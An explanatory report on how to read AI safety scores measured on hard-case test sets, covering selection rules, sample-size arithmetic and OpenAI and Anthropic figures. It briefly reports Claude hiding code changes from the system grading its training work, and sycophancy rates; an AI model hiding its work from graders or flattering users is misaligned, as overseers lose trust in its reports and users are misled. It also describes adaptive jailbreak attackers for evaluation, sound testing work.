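# How to read safety improvements measured on hard test cases

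## What hard-case safety tests are and why laboratories use them

Companies that build AI language models test each new model for unsafe behaviour before release and publish the results, usually in a document called a system card. Many of these results are percentages of test conversations in which the model replied acceptably. When the percentage rises from one model to the next, the company reports a safety improvement.

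OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT, reported a large safety improvement in October 2025. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compared an update of its GPT-5 model with the previous version on more than 1,000 challenging conversations about mental health. The old version complied with the company's guidelines 27% of the time and the new one 92%. Anyone who uses or regulates ChatGPT will want to know how often the model fails its users and how much that has changed.

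OpenAI picked the test conversations because they were likely to go wrong, and warned in the same post that error rates on them "are not representative of average production traffic". Readers therefore can't use the two percentages to answer either question. They can't conclude, for instance, that the old version mishandled 73% of the mental health conversations people had with it.

### The basic terms

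In this report, a test set is a fixed collection of conversations, each ending with a message from the user. The model being tested writes the next reply, and a grader, either a person or another AI model, decides whether that reply breaks the developer's safety policy. OpenAI uses AI graders for most of the safety scores in its system cards.

The failure rate is the share of replies that the grader judges to break the policy, so a score of 92% on a test set is a failure rate of 8% on that set. A failure rate means little unless the reader knows which replies were counted. Failing on 8% of replies to hand-picked conversations is very different from failing on 8% of all replies to all users.

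Ordinary use, which developers also call production traffic, is all the real conversations that people have with a deployed model. A representative sample is drawn at random from ordinary use, so its failure rate estimates the failure rate in ordinary use, subject to random error. A hard-case set is a set of test conversations chosen because they are likely to make a model fail. The mental health set is a hard-case set. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built it around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well.

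OpenAI's main hard-case set goes by two names, Production Benchmarks and Challenging Prompts. The first is easy to misread. The set's conversations do derive from production traffic, but real conversations can be very unusual, and a collection of those that went wrong does not represent typical traffic.

### Older tests stopped telling models apart

OpenAI's earlier test set, the Standard Disallowed Content Evaluation, checked how models responded to requests for forbidden material such as hateful content or illicit advice. By the summer of 2025, nearly every recent model passed nearly all of it, a condition researchers call saturation. In August, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) acknowledged that the Standard set no longer gave a useful signal of incremental change. The company planned to stop publishing it and instead report the Production Benchmarks, a set of multi-turn conversations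 designed to be harder.

The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which OpenAI also published that month, shows the scale of the problem. It reports results on both sets for the two models it covers, which anyone can download, and for two older models, o4-mini and GPT-4o. The figures below are pass rates.

| Category | Test set | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
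| Violent illicit advice | Standard | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | Production Benchmarks | 81.7% | 74.4% | 84.5% | 63.3% |
| Non-violent illicit advice | Standard | 100% | 98.3% | 99.1% | 98.3% |
| | Production Benchmarks | 69.2% | 65.6% | 65.8% | 57.3% |
| Sexual content involving minors | Standard | 100% | 97.1% | 99.0% | 100% |
| | Production Benchmarks | 96.7% | 86.6% | 86.2% | 93.9% |

The older Standard set cannot be used to rank the four models on violent illicit advice, but on the newer Production Benchmarks the best and worst models are 21 percentage points apart. GPT-4o passed every Standard item in this category and failed more than a third of the Production Benchmarks items, so a developer with only the Standard set would have had no sign that anything was left to fix.

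Harder tests also become too easy as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that by September 2026 OpenAI had retired two of its tests for prompt injection (attacks that hide instructions in material the model reads) because recent models scored at or near the maximum.

### Serious failures are rare

Saturation is a reason to look for harder conversations, though not obviously a reason to give up on random ones. Readers could answer their two questions directly from a random sample of ordinary use, but such a sample contains few failures.

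Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured failures per 100,000 turns (model replies) in real ChatGPT traffic. For GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, they found about 4 failures per 100,000 turns on self-harm, 11 on non-violent wrongdoing and 110 on sexual content. At a rate of 10 per 100,000, a random sample of 1,000 replies would contain no failures nine times out of ten.

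Laboratories use hard-case tests partly because dangerous situations are uncommon. In its October post, OpenAI estimated that about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, someone sampling at random would have to read about ten million messages to find a thousand relevant ones. An automatic filter that caught every relevant message but wrongly flagged 1% of the others would still return about a hundred false alarms for each true case. Doctors who screen for rare diseases have the same problem, as OpenAI points out.

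### The difference in numbers

The number of conversations needed to show that a new model fails less often than an old one depends partly on the significance level and power chosen for the comparison. Gan (2025) sets out the conventional values, 5% and 80%, in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*. A significance level of 5% means that if the two models are equally safe, the comparison will wrongly find a difference 5% of the time. A power of 80% means that if a difference of the expected size is real, the comparison will detect it 80% of the time.

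Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a general sample-size formula for tests of language models. For pass/fail results, with each model answering its own separately drawn conversations, it reduces to this:

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

- n is the number of conversations that each model must answer.
- p₁ is the old model's failure rate and p₂ the new model's, both as fractions of one.
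- α is the significance level, 0.05. The matching value from the normal (bell-shaped) curve, z_α/2, is 1.960.
- β is the chance of missing a real difference, which is 0.20 at 80% power. Its value, z_β, is 0.842.
- p(1 − p) is the variance of a single pass/fail result, a measure of how much it varies by chance.

The gap between two observed failure rates varies from sample to sample. The typical size of that variation, the standard error, is √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ n). An observed gap must be at least 1.96 standard errors wide to count as significant. The true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors wider, so that chance puts the observed gap below the threshold no more than one time in five. Setting p₁ − p₂ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives the formula.

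Suppose an update halves the failure rate. The table shows failures falling from 10 to 5 per 100,000 turns in a random sample of ordinary use, and from 20% to 10% in a hard-case set.

| | Random sample | Hard-case set |
|---|---|---|
| Old failure rate, p₁ | 0.0001 | 0.20 |
| New failure rate, p₂ | 0.00005 | 0.10 |
| p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) | 0.00015 | 0.25 |
| (p₁ − p₂)² | 0.0000000025 | 0.01 |
| Conversations needed per model, n | about 471,000 | about 197 |
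| Failures expected, old model and new | 47 and 24 | 39 and 20 |

The random sample has to be about 2,400 times larger. (A slightly different version of the formula, in the medical guide *Statistical primer*, gives nearly the same answers, 471,000 and 199.) As the bottom row shows, both comparisons rest on a few dozen failures from each model. Finding them takes far more conversations in ordinary use, where the old model fails once in ten thousand replies, than on the hard-case set, where it fails once in five. When a small failure rate halves, n is roughly 47 divided by the old rate, so a failure ten times rarer needs a sample ten times larger.

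A developer with hundreds of millions of users can collect 471,000 conversations. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million, replaying past conversations with newer models. But to test a model on 471,000 conversations, the developer must generate and grade a new reply to each one, then repeat this for each candidate version it wants to compare. Generating and grading replies to 200 cases costs very little.

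The figure of 200 is only a guide. The comparison is more precise if both models answer the same conversations, as they normally do on a hard-case set, because some of the chance in which conversations were selected affects both models alike. In one of Miller's examples, this removes a third of the variance. Near-duplicate conversations make the comparison less precise, since ten versions of one conversation carry less information than ten different ones.

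Some published categories also seem too small to reliably detect modest improvements. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports gore scores for seven models, and each score matches a whole number of passes out of 65. If the set does hold 65 conversations, a 20% failure rate would have to fall to about 4% for a comparison of two separate samples of that size to reliably detect the change.

### Finding weaknesses and estimating frequency

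Two hundred hard cases can show that failures fell by half on the hard-case set, but not that they fell by half in ordinary use. The formula can't show this either, because both failure rates are inputs to it and apply only to the conversations the tester chose.

A safety score can serve two purposes, and Williams and colleagues describe pre-release tests in general as trying to serve both. One is to find weaknesses by putting the model in difficult situations, including very uncommon ones, and seeing where it fails. The other is to estimate how often the model will misbehave once people are using it.

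Laboratories build hard-case sets to find weaknesses. An unrepresentative selection helps with this, because a conversation that every model handles well doesn't show developers what to fix. When OpenAI tested gpt-5-main, the faster of the two main GPT-5 models, on the Production Benchmarks in August 2025, it scored significantly worse than its predecessor GPT-4o on threatening hate speech and on sexually exploitative content. According to OpenAI's system card, researchers read the failing replies in the second category, judged the violations to be of low severity, and marked both categories for further work. They didn't need to know how many users would see such replies to do this.

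Hard cases are also the practical way to study the rarest failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a random sample of one million. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit of its method, which replays past conversations, at about 1 in 200,000 messages. For rarer failures, the company still relies on targeted tests and on people who deliberately try to make the model misbehave.

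Estimating how often a model fails in use requires a representative sample, because the failure rate on a hard-case set depends on which conversations its makers chose. Suppose the old model fails on 200 of 1,000 conversations and the new one fails on 100. Adding 1,000 easy conversations that both models pass would lower the failure rates from 20% and 10% to 10% and 5%. Swapping in more conversations of the kind that the update fixed would increase the measured improvement, but neither change to the set would affect any user.

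OpenAI now reports results for the two purposes separately. The GPT-5.6 card gives scores on the Production Benchmarks, which OpenAI says it made difficult on purpose, and a separate forecast of violations in ordinary use, based on replayed conversations. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that release, the forecast for harassment is about 8.6 violations per 100,000 turns.

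## Finding out how the test cases were chosen

Every test set has a selection rule, the procedure for choosing which conversations go into it. Anthropic's post on protecting users' well-being shows how much this rule can matter. The company tested two of its models, Claude Opus 4.1 and the newer Opus 4.5, on suicide and self-harm in three ways. The percentages are the shares of cases in which the model responded appropriately.

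| Test conversations | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single risky messages written for the test | 97.2% | 98.6% | 1.4 points |
| Longer test conversations of varying severity | 56% | 86% | 30 points |
| Real conversations begun by older Claude models | 36% | 91% | 55 points |

The two models look nearly equal in the first row, while the last row alone makes it look as if Anthropic greatly improved its model. The tests also differ in length and format, so the selection rule doesn't explain the whole spread in results.

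Developers usually describe the selection rule in a sentence or two above the table of scores, though part of it is sometimes elsewhere in the document. They rarely use the term "selection rule".

### Real conversations that an earlier model handled badly

OpenAI's Production Benchmarks follow this rule. In the October 2025 addendum to its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI described its new tests for mental health and emotional reliance (unhealthy attachment to the chatbot) as "built around cases in which our existing models were not yet giving ideal responses".

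A test set built from the failures of an existing model (the source model) leaves out most of what existing models already do well, so it is a poor way to find out whether an update has broken something that used to work. It also puts the source model at a disadvantage against a new model, because the cases were chosen from those the source model got wrong, without regard to how the new model would do on them.

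"Built around" is vague, however. The August version of GPT-5 passed 27% of the mental health cases, so the set is not simply a list of that model's failures. OpenAI may have included failures from other models or written variations on the original conversations. A model's replies also vary between attempts, so it can pass a case it once failed.

The addendum's other scores show why the choice of cases matters. Between the August and October versions of GPT-5, the pass rate rose by 65 percentage points on mental health and 47 on emotional reliance. On the eleven older categories, the change ranged from a fall of 0.8 points to a rise of 12.5. The two larger gains surely came partly from OpenAI aiming the update at emotional distress and working on it with more than 170 mental health experts. But OpenAI also created the two new tests after it had launched the August model, so that model was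 one of the "existing models" whose failures could have shaped them.

OpenAI has kept repeating the sentence almost word for word, but has applied it to more tests. In October 2025 it most naturally read as covering only the two new tests. By March 2026, in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), it covered all the Production Benchmarks. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card also applied it to tests in which an AI model plays the user. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra repeated it in September, with a similar caveat for tests on users under 18.

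The three 2026 cards also describe the Production Benchmarks as "conversations representative of challenging examples from production data", which is different from a representative sample of all production data.

### What OpenAI leaves unsaid

OpenAI does not say which models supplied the failures, when it collected them, how many conversations it searched or how many it kept. The source models matter most, because the GPT-6 Astra card compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol supplied many of the failures, the comparison favours Astra. The comparison is fairer if all the failures came from 2025 models, because then the test cases were not selected for either model's mistakes.

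Readers can sometimes partly infer from the scores how the cases were chosen. On extremism, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card reports that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 passed every case, so the cases were probably not chosen from failures by the current versions of those models. The other scores in that row (92.5%, 96.2% and 98.1%) match whole numbers of passes out of 53. If the category has 53 conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol passed two more than GPT-5.5.

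Other results can't be interpreted without the missing information. On the mental health test with simulated users, GPT-5.4 scored 98.5%, GPT-5.5 82.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 99.1%. OpenAI introduced this test before it released any of the three. If it hasn't changed the cases since, GPT-5.5 did worse than GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.6 Sol reversed the decline. If it has added cases that GPT-5.5 failed, the selection partly explains both the drop and the recovery. The date of the last revision would help to show which happened.

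OpenAI has been more specific about a different test, which checks whether a model's answers become stereotyped when the user has a typically male or female name. The GPT-5.4 card names GPT-4o-mini as the source model and gives the size of the set as more than 600 prompts. OpenAI says the prompts are about ten times harder than ordinary use, so it divides the measured bias by ten before reporting it. That factor may not hold for newer models, but readers can at least see that OpenAI assumes it.

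### Conversations that users flagged

Test cases can also come from users who report bad replies. To test factual accuracy, OpenAI used ChatGPT conversations that users of its earlier models had flagged as containing errors. This leaves out errors that nobody noticed, and users probably notice convincing mistakes less often than obvious ones. It also puts the earlier models at a disadvantage, because each case was chosen for a mistake that one of them made.

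OpenAI measured how often GPT-5.6 Sol's new replies contained any factual error and how often they repeated the error the user had flagged. Sol made slightly fewer errors overall than GPT-5.5 but repeated the flagged errors significantly less often. The selection rule affects the second measure more because, if the user was right, the source model made the flagged error in the original conversation, whereas a new model can avoid that error and make a different one. The first measure, which shows the smaller gain, is therefore a better guide to how accurate the new model is.

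### Attacks aimed at earlier models

A jailbreak is a prompt meant to get around a model's safety training. To test GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI assembled a fixed set of jailbreaks written by other AI models told to attack past GPT models. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused less often than Astra, which OpenAI says it expected because the prompts were designed to defeat earlier models. The set leaves out attacks that would work on Astra but not on its predecessors, since nobody was looking for them when the prompts were written.

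A new model has a further advantage if its training included similar attacks. In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI acknowledged that both of its prompt injection tests came from the same data it had used for training, so they did not show how well the model would handle new attacks. For Astra, OpenAI took half the prompts in each jailbreak test from an attacker it had kept out of training. This makes the tests a better check on unfamiliar attacks, but those prompts were still aimed at older models.

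Anthropic (2026) reports a similar test in its Transparency Hub, a collection of summaries of its safety results. The security company Gray Swan trained an automated attacker against previous Claude models and ran it 200 times on each of 54 scenarios. On coding tasks, 58% of the attempts against Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded, compared with fewer than 0.1% against the newer Haiku 5.5. On a separate benchmark that Gray Swan created with British and American government institutes, the chance that an attacker would succeed within 15 attempts fell from 83.2% to 7.1%. The two tests count successes differently, so the sizes of the gains aren't comparable. But Haiku 5.5 did much better on both, so the attacker's training against previous models is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

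Some attackers adapt to whichever model they face. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, the attacker reads the model's answers and changes its strategy over several turns. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts, so the score depends heavily on n. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting unsafe help, the model would pass about 90% of the time with 10 attempts and about 37% of the time with 100. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 describes an attacker that can send 400 requests and return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else.

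Adaptive attacks don't automatically favour the newer model, because the attacker looks for weaknesses in each model separately. They don't represent ordinary users, few of whom would try 400 times. Comparing two models is fair only if the attacker and its budget are the same for both.

### Scenarios written for the test

Testers can also write cases without looking at any model's failures. Anthropic wrote its single-message tests on suicide and self-harm this way. They include clearly dangerous requests, harmless ones such as questions about prevention research, and ambiguous ones. The harmless requests show whether a model has become safer merely by refusing more often.

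Written cases leave out whatever their writers didn't think of, and they can be too easy. Even the older model scored 97.2% in the first row of the table above. But written cases don't inherently put any model at a disadvantage, as long as the writers didn't adjust them in response to a particular model's mistakes.

Older models can therefore come out ahead. Across 16 policy areas and seven languages, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response to 94.67% of harmful requests, against 96.34% for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic had released earlier. Anthropic traced most of the gap to questions about illegal drugs and noted that its grading is deliberately strict. Many of the replies that it marked as failures discouraged drug use but included procedural detail. (Anthropic has since upgraded the model, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced in November.)

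Test writers can also start from real conversations. For its election tests, Anthropic wrote 300 harmful and 300 legitimate requests based on patterns it had seen in real use. Haiku 5.5 handled all the harmful requests safely and refused one of the 300 legitimate ones (0.33%). The requests resemble what people ask, but the mix doesn't reflect how often they ask it. Half of the test requests are harmful, which is presumably a much larger share than in ordinary conversations about elections.

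### Simulated users

A single message can't show how a model behaves as a conversation develops, so laboratories also have one AI model play the user. For the longer conversations in the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic's policy experts wrote a description of each user's character, aims and tactics, and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the user's messages. Anthropic counted a conversation as a success only if the tested model behaved appropriately throughout. These are the results for suicide and self-harm:

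| Model | Without added instructions | On claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) |
| Opus 5 | 69% (± 9) | 90% (± 9) |
| Sonnet 5 | 63% (± 10) | 90% (± 6) |
| Fable 5 | 58% (± 14) | 100% |
| Mythos 5 | 54% (± 14) | not available |

On claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, the models also receive a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that includes safety guidance. In the results without this prompt, the margins of error are too wide to rank the five models. The test also appears to be small, since a score of 60% with a margin of 14 points corresponds to about 47 independent conversations if these are ordinary 95% margins.

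A test can also be less varied than its number of conversations suggests. For its new test on influence operations, such as networks of fake online accounts, Anthropic generated 160 conversations from only 16 scenarios.

Simulated users leave out behaviour that the experts didn't describe or that the simulating model imitates badly. Whether tests with simulated users disadvantage an older model depends on where the scenarios came from. Anthropic based its scenarios on its experts' descriptions. OpenAI built its tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so they may disadvantage those models in the same way as the Production Benchmarks.

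Scores from different dates can also mislead, because Anthropic revises its tests and warns that older models' scores vary from card to card as a result. Opus 4.5 scored 86% on long conversations about suicide and self-harm in Anthropic's earlier post, and Fable 5.1 scored 60% in September 2026. Some of that drop may be real. Anthropic reported some regressions on this subject in its June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, though it said it had largely dealt with them by changing the claude.ai system prompt. Running Opus 4.5 on the current test would show how much of the gap comes from changes to the test.

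### Replayed conversations

In a replay, a new model receives the beginning of a real past conversation and writes the next reply. Laboratories use replays both to estimate ordinary failure rates and to test hard cases, so a reader can't tell from the word "replay" how a laboratory chose the conversations.

To forecast GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour, OpenAI sampled uniformly from past conversations with GPT-5.5. It left out conversations that included media other than text and those from users who had not allowed it to use their data. Within those limits, the sample approximates ordinary use, without favouring cases where either model failed. It still differs from real use of Sol because the users were responding to GPT-5.5 and might have written something else to Sol.

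By contrast, Anthropic's replay test on suicide and self-harm, the last row of the first table, used conversations that people had shared with the company through the Feedback button. In them, users talked about mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm, and older Claude models had written the replies so far. The tested model treats those replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them, which makes it harder to change course. As Anthropic explains, the test measures whether a model can recover from a bad start, not how likely it is to respond well from the beginning.

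Later in the post, in a passage on sycophancy (the tendency to tell people what they want to hear), Anthropic says that it filtered the self-harm conversations for inappropriate replies but did not specifically filter the sycophancy ones. The self-harm set therefore leaves out conversations that the older models handled well, as well as any that users didn't share. Anthropic doesn't name the older models, but if Opus 4.1 was one of them, its score of 36% is partly a result of selecting conversations in which it had failed.

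Models can also score low on test cases that were not filtered for failures. On the unfiltered sycophancy set, Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately only 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 37%. Anthropic attributes the results to a trade-off between warmth and willingness to push back. Some of the conversations may also have needed little correction, which would make a low score hard to interpret.

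Anthropic later studied conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. It reported sycophancy in 9% of them overall and in 25% of those about relationships (quoted in Willison, 2026). To find out whether a newer model had improved, Anthropic used another stress test built from conversations that people had shared through the Feedback button. A reader can't simply apply the improvement on that test to the 9%, because the two figures describe differently chosen conversations.

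In the most extreme kind of replay, every case begins with a known failure. Anthropic gave models the records of training exercises in which Claude had hidden code changes from the system that graded its work, and asked them to summarise the work. Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentioned the hidden changes 96.2% of the time. Because every record already contained hidden changes, this figure doesn't measure how often the model makes them.

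### Questions to answer before reading a score

- Who wrote the users' messages: real users, the testers or another AI model?
- Did a model's failures, or users' complaints about it, help to decide which cases went in? If so, is that model one of those in the table? Where the developer doesn't say, the previous model may have a handicap.
- When did the developer choose the cases, and has it changed them since?
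- How many conversations did it search, and how many did it keep?
- Did the new model train on these cases or on similar ones?
- Did every model answer the same cases, or did the user or attacker adapt to each model?

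## Putting a reported improvement into comparable numbers

In October 2025, OpenAI reported how its GPT-5 update had changed replies in mental health conversations. Compliance on a set of hard cases rose from 27% to 92%, failures in production traffic fell by an estimated 65%, and clinicians who rated replies found 39% fewer undesired ones. The production estimate is a share of the old failures. By that measure, failures on the hard cases fell by 89%, from 73% to 8%. Compliance on the hard cases also rose by 65 percentage points, but the match with the production estimate is a coincidence because the two figures measure different things.

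### The conversion

Readers can compare such results by working out the same four numbers for each:

- the old failure rate and the new failure rate (if the developer gives pass rates, subtract each from 100%)
- the percentage-point change, which is the old failure rate minus the new one
- the relative reduction, which is the percentage-point change divided by the old failure rate

On OpenAI's self-harm test, for example, compliance rose from 77% to 91%, so the failure rate fell from 23% to 9%, a drop of 14 percentage points. Dividing 14 by 23 gives a relative reduction of 61%.

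The same result is also an 18% rise in the pass rate, because 91 is 18% more than 77. A developer could truthfully describe this update as an improvement of 14 points, 18% or 61%, so readers learn very little from "improved by" alone.

If you know the relative reduction and either the old or the new failure rate, you can work out the other rate, because the new rate equals the old rate × (1 − relative reduction). You can't work out either rate from the relative reduction alone, since a 65% reduction could take failures from 20% to 7%, or from 1% to 0.35%. You also can't tell how much failures fell from the new pass rate alone. For example, OpenAI reported that its latest models were over 95% reliable in long, challenging conversations, which puts their failure rate below 5% but doesn't show how high it was before.

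### OpenAI's October 2025 update in full

The table gives all nine results that OpenAI reported for the three areas. A dash marks a number that it did not publish.

| Area | Measurement | Compared with | Old failure rate | New failure rate | Change in points | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | Hard-case set | August GPT-5 | 73% | 8% | 65 | 89% |
| | Production traffic | August GPT-5 | – | – | – | 65% |
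| | Clinicians (n = 677) | GPT-4o | – | – | – | 39% |
| Emotional reliance | Hard-case set | August GPT-5 | 50% | 3% | 47 | 94% |
| | Production traffic | August GPT-5 | – | – | – | 80% |
| | Clinicians (n = 507) | GPT-4o | – | – | – | 42% |
| Self-harm and suicide | Hard-case set | August GPT-5 | 23% | 9% | 14 | 61% |
| | Production traffic | August GPT-5 | – | – | – | 65% |
| | Clinicians (n = 630) | GPT-4o | – | – | – | 52% |

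Only the hard-case rows are complete. The other six results give roughly the share of failures eliminated, but not the failure rate before or after.

Relative reductions are easier to compare when converted to the share of failures that remained. For every 100 mental health failures by the August model, the October model had about 11 on the test and 35 in production. For emotional reliance, the figures are 6 and 20. In both areas, the share that remained was about three times as large in production as on the test. Anyone who assumed that the test result carried over to ChatGPT's users would have expected far too few failures.

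Self-harm is an exception to this pattern, with about 39 of every 100 failures remaining on the test and 35 in production. But OpenAI credits the production result to "additional safeguards and the improved model". Around the same time, it had begun sending some sensitive conversations to safer models and had expanded access to crisis hotlines. A test of the model alone doesn't include the effect of these measures, so the close match may be a coincidence.

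OpenAI describes the 65% production figure for mental health as the reduction for "challenging conversations related to mental health issues" in recent traffic, but it doesn't explain how it decided which conversations were challenging. The figure may therefore not apply to every conversation in which a user shows signs of psychosis or mania, let alone to everything people ask ChatGPT.

The clinicians' results are even harder to compare. The three values of n add up to 1,814, which fits OpenAI's statement that experts reviewed more than 1,800 model responses, so n probably counts responses, not conversations. More importantly, the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, which is older than the August GPT-5. Suppose GPT-4o gave undesired answers 30% of the time. A 39% reduction would bring the new model to about 18%. If the August GPT-5 had failed 50% of the time on the same conversations,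 that same 18% would be a 63% reduction.

OpenAI's automated grader may have been too generous, but the clinicians' percentages could also be smaller because GPT-4o handled these conversations better than the August GPT-5 did, or because the clinicians read easier or harder conversations than those in the automated test. The clinicians also did not always agree with each other. Scores for all three models on the same conversations would help to distinguish these explanations.

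### The thirteen categories in the addendum

The addendum that OpenAI published with the post gives scores for the August and October models in 13 categories. These are the scores as failure rates, in order of relative reduction:

| Category | August | October | Change in points | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance (new set) | 49.3% | 2.4% | 46.9 | 95% |
| Mental health (new set) | 72.7% | 7.4% | 65.3 | 90% |
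| Sexual/exploitative | 21.5% | 9.0% | 12.5 | 58% |
| Sexual/minors | 9.4% | 4.1% | 5.3 | 56% |
| Self-harm/intent | 12.6% | 6.7% | 5.9 | 47% |
| Self-harm/instructions | 19.5% | 11.0% | 8.5 | 44% |
| Illicit/non-violent | 28.0% | 20.0% | 8.0 | 29% |
| Non-violent hate | 20.0% | 14.7% | 5.3 | 27% |
| Personal data | 12.4% | 9.2% | 3.2 | 26% |
| Illicit/violent | 21.8% | 16.6% | 5.2 | 24% |
| Harassment/threatening | 34.7% | 29.4% | 5.3 | 15% |
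| Hate/threatening | 22.0% | 20.9% | 1.1 | 5% |
| Extremism | 6.7% | 7.5% | −0.8 | 12% rise |

Three of the categories improved by 5.3 points each. That improvement removed more than half of the failures on sexual content involving minors, about a quarter of those on non-violent hate and less than a sixth of those on threatening harassment. A reader who looked only at the point changes would rate the three improvements as equal.

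The two new sets stand out less in relative terms than in points. In points, the largest change on an older set was about a quarter of the change on emotional reliance. In relative terms, the two changes were 58% and 95%. Part of the difference in points is due to the August model failing so often on the new sets, since a category that starts with a 9.4% failure rate can't improve by 47 points.

The rest could come from OpenAI's focus on these two areas in training. It could also come from OpenAI's choice of cases, since cases picked for a bad result tend to give a better one when measured again. The table doesn't show how much each contributed.

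Self-harm offers a partial check, since OpenAI targeted it too but measured it on older sets. Failures there fell by a little under half, which is more than in most of the older categories but much less than on the new sets. This would fit both training and case selection having an effect. The smaller fall than on the new sets could also be because OpenAI had worked on suicide and self-harm for longer and may have already fixed the easiest problems. The two categories of sexual content also make the comparison harder to interpret, because their failures fell by more than those on self-harm even though OpenAI didn't name them as a focus of the update.

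### Checking that two figures share a baseline

A relative reduction only makes sense if the old and new failure rates come from the same test, run in the same way. A shared name doesn't show that two tests are the same. For mental health and emotional reliance, the percentages in OpenAI's post match the scores in the addendum with the decimals cut off, so they almost certainly come from the same tests. For self-harm, they don't match. The August model scored 77% in the post, but 87.4% and 80.5% on the addendum's two self-harm sets. Both scores are above 77%, so no combination of the two sets could produce that figure.

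OpenAI may have used different conversations or a stricter standard. In the addendum, a reply passes if it contains no disallowed content, whereas the post measures compliance with "desired behavior", and OpenAI says there that it rated responses on several safety conditions. Combining the old score from the post (77%) with the new one from the addendum's intent set (93.3%) would give a relative reduction of 71%. The correct figures are 61% for the post's test and 47% for the intent set.

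As with Anthropic's tests, scores can also change between documents when the name of the test stays the same. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) came out 16 days after the October addendum and gave new scores for the same August and October models. These are the failure rates in three categories:

| Category | Published | August model | October model | Relative reduction |
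|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | October | 49.3% | 2.4% | 95% |
| | November | 31.2% | 1.4% | 96% |
| Self-harm/intent | October | 12.6% | 6.7% | 47% |
| | November | 10.7% | 10.7% | 0% |
| Extremism | October | 6.7% | 7.5% | 12% rise |
| | November | 7.8% | 2.2% | 72% |

On emotional reliance, the August model's failure rate fell by 18 points without any announced change to the model. If both versions of the test held about 1,000 conversations, chance would rarely move the score by more than about 4 points. OpenAI probably changed the cases or the grading, as it had warned in October that the new tests might evolve. The relative reduction on emotional reliance hardly changed, so that result looks fairly robust. The improvement on self-harm/intent disappeared, while extremism went from a slight decline to a large improvement. Neither version of those last two results deserves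 much weight.

The November document also compares the October model with its successor, GPT-5.1 Instant. On emotional reliance, the pass rate fell from 98.6% to 94.5%, which OpenAI describes as a "slight regression". The failure rate rose from 1.4% to 5.5%, so the new model failed about four times as often. On mental health, where OpenAI used the same phrase, the failure rate roughly doubled, from 5.6% to 11.7%. When pass rates are close to 100%, a change of a few points can mean a large relative change in the number of failures.

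StrongReject, a test that inserts known jailbreaks into harmful requests, shows an even larger discrepancy. In October, OpenAI reported scores between 92.6% and 96.7% for the August model across four kinds of request. In November, it reported a single score of 68.3% for the same model under the same test name. Comparing a new model's score on one version with the August model's score on the other would mostly measure the difference between the tests.

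The baseline also needs a date and a description of the product. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an independent audit, ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5. It found large differences between the chat interface that consumers use and the API, through which programmers reach a model. It also got opposite results from API tests of ChatGPT-5 in August and October. The audit is small, but it gives reason to distrust any comparison in which the old figure comes from the API and the new one from the app, or in which "GPT-5" appears without a version date.

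### How news outlets repeated the figures

Several news outlets reported OpenAI's October figures within days, and many of their mistakes came from confusing the four numbers with one another. A reduction of 65% to 80% leaves 20% to 35% of the old failures, but heise online's *ChatGPT* said this meant that more than 20% of responses still fell short. An 80% reduction would leave 20% of responses failing only if every response had failed before. The article also applied the 27% and 92% to all conversations that show signs of psychosis or mania, though its question about why OpenAI had used GPT-4o for one of the comparisons was sensible.

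Zeff (2025), in *OpenAI says over a million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*, reported the 65% fall in failures as "desirable responses" to mental health issues "roughly 65% more" often, which means something very different. If the old model had responded well 90% of the time, a 65% fall in failures would raise that to 96.5%, which is only 7% more good responses. If a model already responds well more than 61% of the time, a 65% rise in good responses is impossible because it would take the rate above 100%.

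Other outlets treated the hard-case score as a rate among users. A Sky News story carried by V2 Radio cited OpenAI's estimate that 1.2 million people a week have conversations showing signs of suicidal planning or intent, along with the 91% score on self-harm. It concluded that "tens of thousands of people" were potentially being exposed to harmful content. Moore's *Over one million people speak to ChatGPT about suicide every week* drew the same conclusion without the word "potentially".

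Neither story explains how it got its figure. Multiplying 1.2 million by the 9% failure rate gives 108,000 people, but this isn't a valid estimate. The 9% comes from a hard-case set, so it is probably too high for a typical reply. But someone in a long conversation receives many replies, and any of them could fail. The true number of people affected could be well below the outlets' figure or above it, and OpenAI's post doesn't give enough information to work it out.

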